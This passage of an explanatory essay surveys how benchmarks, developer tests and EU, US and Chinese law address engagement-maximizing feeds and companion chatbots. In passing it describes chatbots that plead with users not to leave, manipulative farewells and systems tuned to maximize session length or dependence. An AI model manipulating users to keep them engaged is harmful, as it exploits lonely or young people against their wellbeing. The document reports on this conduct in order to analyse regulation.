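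These benchmarks measure chatbots' behavior, and their value depends on how well that behavior predicts harm. A benchmark like *INTIMA* would probably classify the warm chatbots from the month-long trial as reinforcing companionship much more often than the cold ones, although users' emotional health turned out the same with both. Its score might predict attachment but not a decline in emotional health. To validate a benchmark properly, researchers would need to score many chatbots, randomly assign people to them, and check months later whether the scores predicted how people were doing.

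Developers have started to run their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations involving emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated scoring rated 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies as acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

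The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the definition of an acceptable reply, chose the conversations and built the scorer. The clinicians it consulted about sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% sounds more exact than the underlying judgments are. An outside auditor could help by writing conversations the developer hasn't seen, since a company that trains against its own test will eventually do well on it whether or not users benefit.

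### What European law can reach

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main law that could force such an audit. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how the design of their recommenders contributes. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks effectively. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can require them to explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them, so the act covers the objective a system optimizes as well as its output.

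In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender breached the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wanted TikTok to make changes that included adapting the recommender (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*).

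The European Commission was more explicit with Meta in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests changes that include making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Drawing on Meta's internal data and documents, the Commission concluded that Meta had disregarded information about how much time minors spend on its apps at night.

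The November finding against TikTok goes furthest, because it concerns a specific signal. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission believes that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as an indicator, rely more on stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly. The first suggestion amounts to asking TikTok to remove a term from its objective. TikTok disputes the findings.

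All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against a company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and argues that the finding's purpose is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can comply with an assessment duty without measuring the relevant harm. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report. TikTok uses "dispersion" models that are supposed to prevent long runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, but it doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. It rates "online engagement risks" as one broad category, which falls from medium-high to medium after safeguards. Part of the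 evidence for the lower rating is the removal of videos that break TikTok's rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits, so, as Isola points out, these removals can't show whether someone still receives a fifth video on the same theme.

Isola also criticizes TikTok for measuring its user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by their effects. A companion app could make the same mistake by reporting how many break reminders it sent without checking whether anybody took a break.

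The DSA applies less clearly to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess, but this remains open. If it doesn't count, OpenAI might have to account for how ChatGPT ranks its sources but not for how it responds to a lonely person. OpenAI will also have to include its advertising in the risk assessment and publish a repository of ads, which would give auditors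 some shared items to inspect.

Under Article 40 of the DSA, vetted outside researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and the adequacy of a company's safeguards. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Access to public data is much less useful for a chatbot than for a feed, because most conversations are private. Even for feeds, companies don't always cooperate. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission made a preliminary finding in October 2025 about researchers' access to public data on TikTok.

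Two proposals would add to these rules. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, covers AI companions and general chatbots as well as social media, games and app stores. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes an article that would prohibit social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Its protections would apply unless the company had established that the user was over 18. Regulators would supervise chatbots under the EU's AI Act and social media under the DSA, so an app that offered both could answer to two sets of authorities.

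The proposal would also bar platforms from recommending content to children solely on the basis of engagement, according to Bot Mutiny. That rule would apply to the objective, but its effect would depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted. If the rule only requires some other signal, a platform could comply by adding a survey score with a tiny weight, and an auditor would have to check whether the score ever changed a ranking. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Such a rule would restrict the output, whatever objective produced it.

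The other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would protect consumers of all ages. It contains nearly twenty new obligations on digital practices (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). One of them would let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Users could then disable autoplay or infinite scroll, but the ranking could still maximize watch time. An off switch would be harder to design for a chatbot, because its addictive features are part of the text it writes.

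### Companion rules in the United States and China

American laws on AI companions deal mainly with output. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

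An earlier version of California's companion chatbot bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The law therefore allows a company to train a companion chatbot to maximize session length, as long as the company makes the required disclosures and handles crises properly.

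New York's law took effect in November 2025 and has a similar scope. A companion must tell users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The company must also have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The state's attorney general enforces the law. An auditor can check most of these requirements with test accounts, which makes them easier to enforce than a rule about the objective. But a companion could make the required disclosure and still plead with users not to leave.

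In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders don't require any company to change what it optimizes. The answers could supply the documents an auditor needs at the start, but the FTC doesn't have to publish them in full.

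In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that addressed the objective directly. The draft prohibited providers from adopting the design goals of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also regulated output by requiring providers to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and barring those offering emotional companionship from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The rule on leaving would cover many of the manipulative farewells described earlier.

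A ban on a design goal is hard to enforce if the company never wrote the goal down. A developer could truthfully say that it aimed for retention and that dependence was an accident. The KIDS Act's phrase "intended or likely" would avoid this problem for social media and video platforms, because a regulator could rely on a design's probable effects without proving what the company wanted.
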